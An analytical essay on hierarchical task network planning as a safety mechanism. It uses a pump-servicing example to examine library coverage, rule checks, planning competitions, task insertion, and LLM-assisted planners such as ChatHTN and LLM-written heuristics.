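If a site requires every plan to be built from the library's approved methods and to pass the rule check, it no longer has to assume that approval of individual methods extends to their combinations, or that the rules cover everything that matters. It needs only the weaker assumption that each harmful plan is excluded by the library or by a rule. For the two pump jobs, the library excludes plans without a flush, and the one-pump rule excludes the 68 plans that isolate both pumps at once.

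The weaker premise can still be false, as the sprinkler example shows. The two checks are also not independent. If each accepts one in ten of the harmful plans proposed, the two together would accept one in a hundred if their errors were unrelated, but still one in ten if both missed the same plans. Shared errors are likely where the same engineers write the methods and the rules. Both checks also use the same operators and initial state, so if the initial state lists pump B as running when it has tripped, both will accept a plan that isolates pump A. SHOP's disqualification in 2000 had the same kind of cause.

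The simplest way to combine the checks is to let SHOP2 produce a plan and then test it against the rules. The test takes little computation, since the checker only has to calculate the states and evaluate each rule on them. Finding a plan that passes can take longer. If SHOP2 returned the 70 plans for the two pump jobs in random order, it would take about 24 attempts on average to reach the first safe one.

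Alternatively, the planner can enforce the rules while planning. Behnke and Biundo write in *X and more Parallelism* that techniques for rewriting the domain so that every solution obeys a temporal-logic formula need either extra actions or a construction that can grow exponentially with the formula. A translation into a satisfiability problem, of the kind Behnke's team used to verify HTN plans, needs neither. A separate check of the finished plan against the rules is still worthwhile because it guards against mistakes in the planner or the translation.

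In 2003, Nau and colleagues reported that TLPlan's creators thought that methods and temporal-logic rules suit different situations and that combining them deserved research. *On the Expressive Power of Planning Formalisms in Conjunction with LTL* (Lin and Bercher, 2022) examines which sets of plans become possible when temporal logic is added to classical or HTN planning. Adding such rules to a totally ordered library creates no new kinds of plan sets, because the intersection of a context-free language and a regular one is context-free. A site could therefore, in principle, rewrite its methods to include every rule. Separate rules are easier to review, however, since the one-pump rule fits on a line and still applies when people change the methods.

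Separate rules are also useful for requests that concern only one plan. In a thesis on HTN planning with user involvement, Behnke analyses the changes users might request and shows that temporal logic can suitably express them. A supervisor could ask, for example, that nobody isolate pump B until pump A has been serviced. Checking a plan against this request is easy, but the problem of changing a plan to satisfy such requests while keeping it sanctioned ranges from NP-complete to undecidable.

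Using both checks also means that either one can wrongly reject a plan. If pump A is the only pump running, the site gets no plan for servicing it, because the rule rejects the library's one plan and the library rejects a plan that starts pump C first.

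## What the planner can no longer do

Suppose pump A has broken down. Pump B is running and due for service, pump C is off, and the site uses the version of isolate that requires another pump to be running. A careful engineer would start C, isolate B, service it and restore it. The planner's model includes an operator for each step, and the steps can be executed in that order. SHOP2 still finds no plan for service-pump(B), because no method contains start(C).

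With the original version of isolate, SHOP2 would return the usual three steps, even though they shut the site down. A gap in a library therefore stops the planner from returning a plan only if the methods or operators also rule out the unsuitable plan that remains.

A supervisor could add start(C) to the task list as a separate task, and the library would then allow the safe plan. But the supervisor would have to think of adding it, so a person would be supplying the part of the plan that the library lacks.

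### Two kinds of completeness

SHOP2's search is working correctly in both cases. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish two senses in which an HTN planner can be complete. Planner completeness means that the planner can return every solution the methods allow. Schema completeness means that the methods, which they call schemas, cover all desirable solutions to all problems of interest. A planning algorithm can guarantee planner completeness, but it cannot guarantee schema completeness, just as it cannot guarantee that the operators are accurate.

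In their travel example, hitchhiking would get the traveller to the destination, but the travel methods include only the bus and the train. An HTN planner that never produces a hitchhiking plan can still have planner completeness. Whether the library has schema completeness depends on whether anyone considers hitchhiking a desirable way to travel, which no program can calculate from the operators.

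Coverage is easier to measure, because it requires only one plan per problem:

coverage = (problems with a sanctioned plan) ÷ (problems with any solution)

In the pump example, one running pump needs service, and each of the other two may be running, off or broken, which gives nine possible situations. The job must end with the serviced pump running, and at least one pump must run throughout.

| State of the other two pumps | Combinations | Is there a solution? | Is there a sanctioned plan? |
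|---|---|---|---|
| at least one running | 5 | yes | yes |
| none running, at least one off | 3 | yes, if a spare starts first | no |
| both broken | 1 | no | no |

The library covers five of the eight solvable problems. Adding a second method that starts a spare pump first would let it cover all eight.

This calculation counts every combination once, however rare it is. The site normally has two pumps running, so a year of routine requests might produce no refusals. The three missing cases arise only when the other two pumps have stopped, so a test on routine work would not reveal them.

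A library with full coverage can also lack plans that people want. When A and B are both running, the library has a plan for servicing A, so that problem counts as covered. But the library excludes the more cautious plan that starts C first. If the site's engineers consider that plan desirable, the library lacks schema completeness.

SHOP2 reports failure the same way whether the library has a gap or the problem has no solution. A classical planner given the same operators and a suitable goal can distinguish the two cases. It would find the plan that starts C when C is off, and would find nothing when both other pumps are broken. Checking a whole library takes much more work. Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that analysing schema completeness requires interactive validation, which can be "quite tedious", and that papers on HTN applications rarely acknowledged its importance. The exception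 they named was Chien's work on image processing for NASA.

### When a refusal is safe

Researchers in reactive planning, who wanted agents to respond to events as they happen instead of relying on plans made in advance, criticised HTN planning as inflexible. An agent that depends on methods is less able to respond to situations that the methods' author did not anticipate. Kambhampati and colleagues call this one of that community's main criticisms. They designed their own planner partly to answer it, and that planner can use individual actions where methods are missing.

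Operators who use the library as a safeguard can reply that the restriction is meant to make the planner refuse to plan in unforeseen situations. Nobody has reviewed what it should do in them, and its model is more likely to omit something important. For example, if contaminated liquid destroyed pump A, starting pump C could destroy C too. A classical planner would still start C, because its model doesn't include contamination. A refusal gives an engineer the chance to find out why A failed.

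This reply is convincing if the site can safely stay as it is until someone decides what to do. With the same library, the planner refuses whether pump B can run for another week without service or is overheating and will fail within the hour. Refusing does little harm in the first case, but in the second, waiting leaves the site without a running pump.

A refusal in the middle of a job can be worse. Suppose the crew has isolated pump A when pump B trips, leaving no pump running. Someone needs to restore A or start C immediately. But service-pump(A) applies only when A is running, and the library has no method for abandoning a half-finished job. Unless someone requests restore(A) or start(C) directly, the planner can't produce a plan. Authors tend to write procedures for jobs that begin in normal conditions, so a library may be least useful in abnormal ones.

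Staff may also respond to a refusal by improvising. If they do the job by hand, with no check against the library or the rules, they still follow an unreviewed plan, even though the planner did not produce one.

Refusing to produce a plan is not a safe default in evacuation planning, because having no plan could be as dangerous for the people waiting as having a flawed one. HICAP, a system at the US Naval Research Laboratory, used SHOP to help experienced planners prepare evacuations. Nau and colleagues wrote in their survey of applications that flawed evacuation plans could have dire consequences, so a human expert had to do the planning or supervise it.

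HICAP's designers expected the library to be incomplete. The standard requirements and operating procedures for evacuations were not enough to produce detailed plans. The designers therefore combined SHOP with NaCoDAE, a program that retrieved parts of plans from earlier evacuations. Either program could use the other to decompose a task. Users could also change tasks by hand in a plan editor, so they could continue when the library had no suitable method.

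### What the competitions measured

With a hand-written library, SHOP2 solved 899 of 904 problems in the 2002 competition. According to Nau and colleagues, even TALPlanner, which solved the fewest problems of the three hand-tailored planners, solved several hundred more than the fully automated planners, which knew only a domain's operators. They suggest that domain knowledge let SHOP2, TLPlan and TALPlanner find solutions with little backtracking.

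The result is good evidence that expert knowledge speeds up planning, but not that a library will cover situations its authors did not foresee. The SHOP2 team put "a great deal of effort" into writing methods for domains the competition had defined, and the test problems came from those same domains. The competition did not include anything like a pump failing in a way nobody had planned for.

The ZenoTravel library in the paper's appendix shows that a successful library can have a simple gap. Its methods fly a plane to a passenger's destination in a single leg, refuelling beforehand if necessary. If the destination is further away than a full tank allows, no method sends the plane to an intermediate city just to refuel. With one passenger and one plane that has no destination of its own, the library then allows no plan, although the operators would permit the stop. SHOP2 failed on only five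 problems in the competition, so this gap can hardly have mattered there, but it would matter to an airline with longer routes.

The 2020 competition was the first with a track dedicated to hierarchical planning. Unlike earlier competitions, this track tested how well planners could exploit a given hierarchy, according to the organisers' preface to *Proceedings of the Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) Track* (2023). Every planner in the track received the same libraries, written in HDDL. The benchmarks again covered known domains. In *From Classical to Hierarchical* (2021), Pellier and Fiorino describe a group of these benchmarks that came from classical planning, including Blocksworld, Depots and Satellite, all with totally ordered methods.

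The leading techniques changed between the 2020 and 2023 HTN competitions. HyperTensioN won in 2020 with an efficient search that used no heuristic, or estimate of the remaining work. Lilotane came second in the total-order track. Schreiber's *Lifted Logic for Task Networks* explains that Lilotane translates the problem into propositional logic and fills in variables only as needed. In 2023, planners that used grounded models and well-informed heuristics did best in most domains. One of them, PandaDealer, won all three total-order categories, which rewarded fast planning, good plans and optimal plans.

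The 2023 track had 22 totally ordered and 10 partially ordered domains, and 28 of the 32 had already appeared in 2020. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem, and the organisers verified every plan. If a planner produced one invalid plan, all its results in that domain counted as unsolved, and invalid plans in more than one domain disqualified it. These checks protected well against faulty planners but could not reveal a missing method, because the verifier checked plans against the library as given.

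The winner of two of the three partial-order categories used a preprocessor that turns a partially ordered problem into a totally ordered one, which another planner then solves (Wu, Olz and colleagues, *Grounded (Lifted) Linearizer at the IPC 2023*). Fixing an order can remove plans that the original library allowed but cannot add any, so in general a planner that considers only one such order may miss a solution.

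Later research has continued to improve the search. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues had large language models write heuristics as Python programs. They adapted a technique that Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp published for classical planning in 2025. They tested the programs in a planner called PyTrich on 180 problems from seven totally ordered domains and compared the results with those of PANDA, the strongest existing system.

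| Planner and heuristic | Problems solved, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| PyTrich, landmark counting | 130 |
| PyTrich, estimate from the task hierarchy | 132 |
| PyTrich, model and search algorithm chosen in advance for each domain | 143 |
| PyTrich, best result from any of the models | 155 |
| PANDA, best single heuristic | 153 |

The total of 155 is an upper limit, because it depends on choosing the model after seeing the results. Even the 143 is based on the best of the chosen model's programs for each problem. The result still suggests that language models can write useful heuristics for HTN planning.

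A language model that writes the heuristic still has no control over which plans are sanctioned. The heuristic affects only the order in which PyTrich explores its options, and PyTrich never discards an option because of its heuristic value. A bad heuristic can slow the search until time runs out, but any plan the search finds still contains only actions that the methods allow.

Meneguzzi and colleagues take the method library as given. As competition papers often do, they use "coverage" to mean the number of problems a planner solves within time and memory limits. No improvement in this coverage would help the site with pump A broken and pump C off, because the library contains no plan for that situation.

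### Plan quality

In 2002, none of the three hand-tailored planners consistently produced the best plans. SHOP2's methods gave it good ways to solve the problems, but they also limited how good its plans could be.

The best plan the methods allow can be as good as the best executable plan for the same goal, but never better. In the ZenoTravel library, a passenger who boards a plane stays on it until it reaches the passenger's destination. Changing to a more economical plane on the way could save fuel, but no method allows it.

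Nau and colleagues tried three ways of getting SHOP2 to produce low-cost plans:

1. They wrote methods that led directly to a good plan. If the aim was to use as little fuel as possible, for example, planes should always fly at the slower speed. This fails when the aim is to save time, because flying faster uses more fuel and can cause delays for refuelling.
2. They ranked the options at each choice by estimated cost, so that SHOP2 tried the cheapest first. This can miss the best plan, because a cheap choice now may lead to expensive ones later. They used this approach extensively in the competition, and it gave satisfactory plans even for the largest problems.
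3. They let SHOP2 keep searching for a cheaper plan after it had found one, using a technique called branch and bound. In trials without a time limit, it finished only the smallest problems in the time the team was willing to wait. With a time limit, it brought no significant improvement across a whole problem set, so they did not use it in the official trials.

They thought the third approach helped so little partly because they had already put so much work into the methods. Even with unlimited time, it would find only the best plan the library allows. The "optimal" categories in 2023 had the same limit, since a winning plan had to have the fewest actions of any permitted plan.

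Some libraries leave the planner nothing to optimise. In Towers, one of the seven domains that Meneguzzi and colleagues tested, at most one method applies in any state, and every system returned plans of the same length. Across all seven, the language models' best heuristics and PANDA's best heuristic both solved 143 problems. Their plans were the same length for 97 of these, while the language models' plans were shorter for 43 and longer for three.

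### The work of writing a library

The ZenoTravel library shows roughly what a small domain requires. The version in the appendix has five physical actions: boarding, leaving the plane, refuelling, and flying slowly or fast. The library uses 13 methods, five rules of inference and nine operators, four of which are for bookkeeping. The competition had four versions of ZenoTravel, and the team wrote a separate domain description for each.

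How hard this work is depends partly on whether suitable procedures already exist. Nau and colleagues also wrote a transport domain for the competition, UM-Translog-2, and found it relatively straightforward to express with methods, but working out a version for classical planners took several months. The lecture slides *Task Decomposition (HTN) Planning* include the question of whether the popularity of HTN planning shows how readily available methods are. By contrast, Shivashankar, Kuter and colleagues wrote in 2012 that models of this kind typically take a lot of human effort.

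These views are compatible if organisations mostly choose HTN planning for work they already do by procedure. Writing down the usual way to service a pump is easy, but writing procedures for every combination of running, idle and broken pumps takes longer, and existing procedures may not cover the last few cases.

A large library may still have poor coverage. Magnaguagno, Meneguzzi and de Silva note in *HyperTensioN* that expert-written HTN domains may repeat preconditions or contain methods that planners rarely use or can never decompose. Such methods make a library harder to write and review without helping the planner solve more problems.

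Operators also take work to write, whichever kind of planner uses them. In an example from Nau and colleagues, it is easy to write that drilling makes a hole, but much harder to model how straight the hole will be or when the drill bit is likely to break. A library built on the simple operator could have excellent coverage in the model and still produce plans that fail in the workshop.

By the end of 2004, people had downloaded SHOP and SHOP2 more than 2,000 times, and dozens of projects had used them. The survey of applications gives no library sizes or authoring times for these projects, so it cannot settle how much work a practical library takes. It does show several ways of making that work manageable:

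- SIFT, a US company, used a modified SHOP2 to plan drone missions. People who were short of time and had no training as drone operators could request reconnaissance missions with general commands, which the planner turned into detailed instructions. The library needed only the types of mission that the system offered. At the time of the survey, the system controlled drones in a realistic simulation.
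- Researchers at the University of Maryland used SHOP2 to combine web services. They developed an algorithm that translates existing descriptions of services directly into methods and operators, so the people who described the services had already done much of the authoring.
- At LAAS, a French government laboratory, researchers working on forest fires connected SHOP2 to specialised software that estimated the cost and duration of drone operations. This saved them from having to express those calculations as methods.

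In the first project, a narrow library suits its users, who can choose a mission without knowing how to fly a drone. But if a fire or an accident calls for a type of mission the library doesn't cover, they may not know how to plan it themselves.

### Experiments with missing methods

In *The GoDeL Planning System* (2013), Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues tested a planner that had only part of the knowledge it could use. GoDeL treats methods as advice. It can also work out intermediate goals or try individual actions, so any executable plan that reaches the goals counts as a solution. A missing method can therefore slow GoDeL down, but in theory it never makes a solvable problem unsolvable.

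They wrote three sets of methods for each of three domains:

- In Logistics, which is about delivering packages by truck and plane, the complete set had three methods: delivery within a city, delivery between cities, and transport between airports. The moderate set left out delivery between cities, and the low set had only delivery within a city.
- In Blocks World, which is about stacking blocks, the complete set had three methods: put one block on another, clear a block, and put a block on the table. The moderate set left out the last of these, and the low set had only the first.
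- Depots combines the other two domains. The complete set had five methods, the moderate set left out everything to do with transport, and the low set had a single method for stacking.

The GoDeL experiments measured what share of the plan came from action chaining with each set of methods. Action chaining is GoDeL's last resort, in which the planner tries any currently executable action, guided only by a general estimate of the distance to the goal.

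| Domain | Complete set | Moderate set | Low set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Blocks World | 9% | 48% | 59% |
| Depots | 8% | 59% | 75% |

The effect of removing methods depends on more than how many are removed. Removing one of the three Logistics methods did not change the amount of action chaining, because GoDeL inferred the intermediate goals that the method would have supplied. Removing one of the three Blocks World methods raised the share of action chaining from 9 to 48 percent, but planning took almost the same time because putting a block on the table is easy without a method. With only one method in Logistics, GoDeL took nearly ten times as long as with the complete set, and its plans were nearly twice as long.

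Without the method for delivery between cities, an ordinary HTN planner such as SHOP2 could not decompose that task, so it would fail on every problem that included a package for another city. GoDeL's results therefore understate the effect of a gap when a planner is strictly confined to its methods. They measure how useful the methods were as guidance, but a site that relies on its library also needs to know how many jobs a gap would make impossible.

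The Depots results also show that a planner can fail to find a plan in time even when its library contains one. With the complete set, GoDeL solved problems of every size, up to 80 packages. With the moderate set it failed only at the largest size, and with the low set it solved nothing above 32 packages. LAMA, a classical planner with no methods, solved nothing above 16. GDP-h, an earlier planner that, like SHOP2, accepts only plans built from its methods, had the complete set but solved no problem with more than 64 packages within the 30-minute limit. GoDeL did significantly better with only the moderate set.

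## What remains of the guarantee when the library is opened

GoDeL treats its methods only as advice, so its library guarantees nothing about which steps a plan contains. Other ways of loosening the restriction keep some of the guarantee, and they differ mainly in how much of an approved procedure must still appear in the plan.

### Search guidance from a language model

An organisation gives up least if it keeps the library closed and lets outside software decide only the order in which the planner tries its options. The heuristics that Meneguzzi and colleagues obtained from language models work this way. For each domain, they gave a language model the domain definition, the smallest and largest test problems, and an example heuristic for another domain. The model then wrote a Python program that takes a search node (a state and the tasks still to do) and estimates how many actions are needed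 to finish.

Each model wrote a batch of candidates per domain, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 20 for each. The researchers ran every candidate on the domain's smallest problem with a 60-second limit and discarded those that crashed or ran out of time. They then selected the remaining candidate that examined the fewest nodes.

When the best model and search algorithm were chosen for each problem in hindsight, the generated heuristics examined fewer nodes than the older estimate from the task hierarchy on 107 of the 132 problems that both solved. The gain was largest in Barman, a domain about mixing drinks, where they typically needed only 2 percent as many. The older estimate assumes the cheapest method for each remaining task, and in Barman that is the method for a task that is already done. A generated program can check the state to see whether the task is done. With the model and search algorithm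 fixed in advance, the typical saving disappeared.

Of the 928 candidate programs, 365 failed a basic check of whether PyTrich could load and call them, and another 81 solved nothing. But none could have produced an unapproved plan, because PyTrich creates new nodes only by executing an action from the task list or applying a method from the library.

The heuristic influences which approved plan the planner returns. In the earlier example, the task service-one-pump let the planner choose between pump A and pump B, the one that supplied the sprinklers. Both plans have the same number of steps, so an accurate estimate would rank them equally. But the prompt also includes an instruction for the model to add small tie-breaking penalties, and such a penalty could favour pump B.

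The heuristic also poses a technical risk because it runs inside the planner and receives the search node itself. A heuristic that altered the node instead of only reading it could in principle corrupt the search. Verifying the finished plan against the library would guard against this.

### Letting the planner add its own actions

Task insertion still requires methods to decompose the given tasks, but it lets the planner add actions to the result. Geier and Bercher define it in two stages. Decomposition turns the initial task network into a network of primitive tasks, and insertion then turns that network into the solution:

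tn₀ →\* tn by decomposition, then tn →\* tn′ by insertion

Each insertion adds one action or one ordering constraint. Only tn′, the network after the insertions, has to be executable, so the added actions can supply conditions that the approved steps need. The definition doesn't allow the planner to insert compound tasks, because inserting the actions that a compound task decomposes into has the same effect.

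This would solve the problem at the site where pump A has broken down, pump C is off and pump B is due for service. The planner could decompose service-pump(B) into its three steps and insert start(C) before them, as a careful engineer would.

The same freedom lets in harmful plans. With the original operators, pumps A and B running and pump C off, the closed library allows one plan for service-pump(A). Inserting a single action gives ten more:

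| Inserted action | Position | Number of plans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| start(C) | anywhere | 4 | harmless |
| service(A) | between isolate(A) and restore(A) | 1 | the crew services the pump twice |
| isolate(B) | before restore(A) | 3 | no pump runs for part of the job |
| isolate(B) | at the end | 1 | pump B stays isolated |
| isolate(A) | at the end | 1 | pump A stays isolated |

Approval of the library now guarantees only that a plan contains an approved procedure, not that it contains nothing else. A goal that required pumps A and B to be running at the end would exclude the five plans that leave a pump isolated. It would still allow a plan in which another inserted step restores pump B after the site has already been without a running pump.

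An inserted action can also defeat the purpose of an approved step. If the method includes flushing, every plan contains isolate, flush, service and restore in that order, but the planner may insert an extra service(A) before the flush. The technician would then open a pump that still contains caustic residue.

### Why insertion makes the problem decidable

Geier and Bercher prove that task insertion makes it decidable whether a plan exists, because it puts a limit on how long the shortest plan can be:

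1. Take any plan and its derivation. If a compound task leads back to itself, cut out the part of the derivation between its two occurrences. The shorter derivation produces only some of the plan's actions, but the planner can put the others back by insertion.
2. Repeat this until no task leads back to itself. If the largest method has b subtasks and there are |C| compound tasks, the derivation now produces at most b^|C| actions.
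3. Before each of these actions, the plan may need inserted actions to reach a suitable state. With |L| atoms there are only 2^|L| possible states, so a longer stretch would visit some state twice, and the planner could leave out the loop.

If a plan exists, there is therefore one with at most this many actions:

b^|C| × (2^|L| + 1)

A program can check every plan up to that length and then stop. Once the pumps are filled in, the pump library has three compound tasks, its method has three steps, and there are 12 atoms. The limit is therefore 3³ × (2¹² + 1) = 110,619 actions, although the job takes only three. The proof shows what is possible in principle, and Geier and Bercher claim only that exponential memory is enough to decide whether a plan exists.

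Without insertion, the argument fails at its first step, because it cuts out actions that the plan may need to be executable. In the earlier undecidability proof, no plan existed if one grammar could produce only "pumps run" and the other only "pumps stop". With insertion, the planner can add second(run) and first(stop), making the plan executable even though the grammars share no sentence.

The problem becomes decidable because the library excludes fewer plans. In principle, a site could always find out whether any plan reaches a forbidden state. But the answer would more often be yes, because the planner could insert actions that lead to that state.

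### Respecting the intent behind the methods

Kambhampati and colleagues wanted a planner that could use individual actions where methods were missing without taking existing procedures apart. They use the term "user intent" for what the methods express about acceptable plans. Their planner works from goals instead of a task list. Whenever a goal or a step needs a condition, the planner looks for something that makes the condition true, subject to these rules:

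- If an action that supplies the condition belongs to a larger task that also supplies it, the planner must add the larger task. Getting off a bus in San Francisco puts the traveller there, but so does the task "travel", so the planner has to add "travel" and use one of its methods. This rules out riding without a ticket.
- If the action belongs to no such task, the planner may add it by itself, unless the author has declared the condition "hierarchicalized". That declaration means that the methods cover every desirable way of achieving the condition. It therefore determines whether the planner may use hitchhiking, which belongs to no method in the example.
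- The author marks some effects of each task as primary, and the planner may add the task only for the sake of those. Otherwise, someone who collects train tickets would have to take a train journey to get one.

At the pump site, the author could declare serviced(p) hierarchicalized but leave running(p) open. If isolate(B) needs another running pump, the planner can add start(C), because no method contains that action. A stray isolate(A) would serve no purpose, because nothing outside the servicing method needs an isolated pump. This excludes the harmful insertions in the table above while allowing the useful one.

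Geier and Bercher object that this approach has no initial tasks that the planner must decompose, and that the methods therefore only make classical planning more efficient. That seems too strong, because Kambhampati's rules exclude the journey without a ticket, which a classical planner would accept.

The planner must still use the methods for any condition they cover. For other conditions, it chooses actions by their modelled preconditions and effects, as a classical planner does. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that an ordinary HTN library could allow the same freedom by giving each such action a one-step method. Leaving running(p) open therefore amounts to approving start(p) as a procedure whenever a plan needs a running pump. In the earlier example of the contaminated liquid, the planner could start pump C.

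### Agents that plan when their recipes fail

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs that choose among stored recipes while they act, and try another recipe if one fails. Some can call a classical planner when they need a new recipe. In earlier systems, the planner returned a plan of basic actions, which no longer showed how the programmer had organised the work. De Silva, Padgham and Sardina argue in *HTN-Like Solutions for Classical Planning Problems* that the new plan should be built from the tasks in the agent's library wherever possible, because the stored recipes describe behaviour the programmer considers acceptable. Such a plan is also more robust, since the agent can try another way of carrying out a task if the first fails.

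One example is a Mars rover that has to send soil results from two places. It could travel to each place in turn and carry out the task "soil experiment" there. But each experiment opens a connection to the lander, sends the results and closes the connection, so the rover would close the connection after the first experiment only to open it again for the second.

De Silva and colleagues prefer a plan that opens the connection once and closes it at the end. It keeps the tasks for travelling and obtaining soil results, but takes the experiment apart. Their algorithm produces such plans in two stages:

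1. Start with all the basic actions of a working plan. Remove actions until the rest still reach the goal but no further action or group of actions can be left out.
2. Work upwards through the decomposition. Wherever all the parts of a task remain and its constraints still hold, replace them with the task.

Finding a plan with nothing left to remove is NP-hard. The second stage takes polynomial time in the size of the decomposition tree.

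As de Silva and colleagues acknowledge, the result need not be a decomposition of the plan the algorithm started from. Whether this matters depends on what the algorithm removed. In the servicing method with a flush, the first stage would remove flush(A), because it has no effects in the model and the goal can be reached without it. The second stage could not reassemble service-pump(A) without flush(A), so the new plan would be isolate, service and restore. If the goal mentioned only serviced(A), the algorithm would remove restore(A) as well.

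The rover example depends on a similar judgement. De Silva and colleagues assume that keeping the connection open uses negligible battery power. If it used much more, closing the connection between experiments might be a sensible precaution whose purpose is missing from the operators.

This approach therefore preserves the programmer's intent only as far as the goal and the operators record it. The site could protect the flush by adding a new atom, flushed(p), that the flush makes true and service(p) requires.

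### A language model that fills gaps in the library

ChatHTN can go further from the library than any of these, because a language model writes the steps of a task for which the library has no working method. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues built it on an ordinary HTN planner whose methods are totally ordered. It takes the first task on its list and proceeds as follows:

1. If the task is primitive, execute its action in the calculated state. If the action isn't executable, this line of search fails.
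2. If the task is compound, try each applicable method. Add the method's subtasks to the list, followed by a verifier task that checks the declared effects of the compound task.
3. If this produces no plan, ask ChatGPT for a sequence of primitive tasks. Put these on the list, again followed by a verifier task, and carry on planning.

Each query takes two prompts. The first gives ChatGPT the operators as Python functions, the current state, and the task with its declared preconditions and effects, along with instructions to break the task into steps without inventing operators. The second is an instruction to turn the answer into a plain list of actions. Neither prompt includes the library's methods, which would show how the organisation normally does related work.

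Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe the model as a resource for when no method applies, but their algorithm also queries it when the methods that apply lead to no plan. This difference matters for a site that uses the library as a safeguard. If pump A is broken, pump C is off and isolate requires another pump to be running, the method for service-pump(B) applies but fails at its first step. SHOP2 would then return no plan, whereas ChatHTN would query the model for another way to do the job.

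### Tests with methods removed

The researchers tested ChatHTN in three domains: delivering packages, cleaning and organising a house with a robot, and finding and rescuing survivors with a drone. In each, they used one problem that required every compound task in the library. They removed either one or all of a task's methods, and gave ChatHTN up to five attempts because ChatGPT's answers varied even with its randomness setting at zero.

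The table shows which attempt succeeded. An asterisk means that ChatHTN found a plan without calling the model.

| Domain | Task | All its methods removed | One method removed at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | transport by truck | 2nd | 1st\*, 1st, 2nd |
| | transport by plane | 1st | 1st\*, 1st, 1st |
| | transport a package (top level) | 4th | 1st\*, 5th |
| House | sweep | 1st | 1st\*, 1st |
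| | organise | 1st | 1st, 1st |
| | clean the house | 1st | 1st, 1st |
| | organise the house | 1st | 1st, 1st |
| | care for the house (top level) | 1st | 1st |
| Rescue | scan an area | 1st | 1st\*, 1st\*, 1st |
| | rescue a survivor | 1st | 1st, 1st |
| | check for survivors | 1st | 1st\*, 1st |
| | search and rescue (top level) | 2nd | 1st, 1st\*, 1st |

With the full library, ChatHTN solved each problem without calling the model. When the researchers made the problems unsolvable by removing a necessary condition, ChatHTN called the model three or four times per domain. The model still proposed steps, but ChatHTN correctly returned no plan.

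ChatHTN eventually found a plan in every case in the table, so a missing method does not always lead to a refusal. The evidence about reliability is much weaker, because the researchers tested only one problem per domain and stopped at the first success. They also describe a test with every method removed, but their results table has no separate entry for it. The model was gpt-4-turbo, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the number of attempts is a poor guide to how many a current system would need.

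### What the soundness proof covers

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues prove that ChatHTN is sound whatever the model proposes. Their definition considers each compound task t in turn. Let s′ be the state after the actions that ChatHTN produced for t. The plan satisfies t if

effects(t) hold in s′

and the rest of the plan satisfies the remaining tasks from s′ onwards. The proof is short. The verifier task for t requires exactly these effects, and ChatHTN can't continue past it unless they hold. The result is valuable because it does not depend on the model's reliability.

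But "sound" means something different for ChatHTN than for SHOP2. SHOP2's soundness proof shows that the methods and operators can generate every plan it returns. ChatHTN's proof shows that the actions are executable and that each task's declared effects hold when the task ends, whether or not anyone approved the steps.

The next table compares what each approach accepts for service-pump(A) when pumps A and B are running and C is off. The approved method includes a flush, and the declared effects are serviced(A) and running(A). In the last column, the method is missing and the model proposes the steps shown.

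| Plan | Closed library | Task insertion | ChatHTN without the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| isolate A, flush A, service A, restore A | accept | accept | accept |
| start C, then those four steps | reject | accept | accept |
| isolate B, then those four steps | reject | accept | accept |
| isolate A, service A, restore A | reject | reject | accept |
| isolate A, flush A, service A | reject | reject | reject |

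ChatHTN accepts the plan without a flush and the plan that isolates both pumps. Making the one-pump rule a precondition of `isolate` would block the second plan, because ChatHTN checks the preconditions of every action the model suggests.

Repeated attempts make gaps in the declared effects more dangerous. Suppose 30 percent of the model's answers are good, 60 percent fail the verifier, and 10 percent are harmful but pass. A single attempt then returns a harmful plan 10 percent of the time. If the planner tries up to five times and stops at the first answer that passes, the figure rises to about 23 percent. Retrying solves more problems, but each new attempt is another chance for a harmful answer to pass the verifier.

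How much of the plan still follows approved methods depends on which method is missing. If only the method for truck transport is missing, the library still determines how the stages of a delivery fit together. If the top-level method is missing, the model writes the whole plan. A decomposition record could mark the steps that came from the model so that a person can check them before anyone carries out the plan.

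Muñoz-Avila and colleagues would like to let the model propose compound tasks as well as actions. This would bring more of the approved methods back into the plan, but nobody would have approved how the model combined them.

### Turning the model's answers into methods

ChatHTN may query the LLM about the same kind of task several times in one plan. Its successor, described in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (November 2025), instead turns an answer into a method and reuses it, but only if the answer passes the verifier.

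To find out when the new method applies, the program works backwards from the task's effects, a technique called goal regression. If g is what must hold after an action, then before the action the following must hold:

(g − add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

The program removes what the action makes true and adds what the action requires. For the answer isolate(A), service(A), restore(A), this gives:

| Point in the plan | What must hold |
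|---|---|
| at the end | serviced(A), running(A) |
| before restore(A) | serviced(A), isolated(A) |
| before service(A) | isolated(A) |
| before isolate(A) | running(A) |

The program then replaces A with a variable. Under the new method, any running pump can be serviced by isolating, servicing and restoring it.

The paper claims this guarantees correct methods, but the formula is reliable only if different variables stand for different objects, because it does not check whether an action deletes something needed later. The verifier tasks would catch the cases where the formula fails.

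For a site that relies on approval, the more serious problem is that regression finds only the minimum conditions under which the steps achieve the declared effects. An expert might add a safety condition, such as having another pump running, but regression can't discover it if no operator requires it. In ChatHTN, a missing flush affects only the part of one plan that the model wrote, but once the program stores the model's answer as a method, every later use of that method repeats the omission.

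The experiments covered package delivery and search and rescue. Their main features were:

| | Package delivery | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Task | move five packages among three cities | find and rescue five survivors with one drone |
| Methods, removed one at a time | 8 | 9 |
| Random problems for each missing method | 10 | 10 |
| Runs of each problem | 3 | 3 |
| Length of successful plans | low 50s to high 70s | 21 to 47 steps |

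Each version of the planner was run 240 times in the first domain and 270 times in the second. With learning, the planner made fewer calls to gpt-4-turbo and solved at least as many problems. The paper gives the call counts and success rates only as bar charts. Setting up the domains and running the experiments cost over $300.

Learning can improve the success rate because each new call risks a wrong answer. If each answer had a 90 percent chance of being right, five independent calls would all succeed only 59 percent of the time, whereas a planner that reused its first correct answer would need only one call. Reuse also saves time, since a call took several seconds and applying a method took a few hundred nanoseconds.

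Success was low in both domains when the method for the top-level task was missing, because ChatGPT then had to write the entire plan. The learned methods also contained only a fixed sequence of actions, so one learned from a place with two survivors could not handle three. A hand-written method can avoid this limit by rescuing one survivor and then calling itself again.

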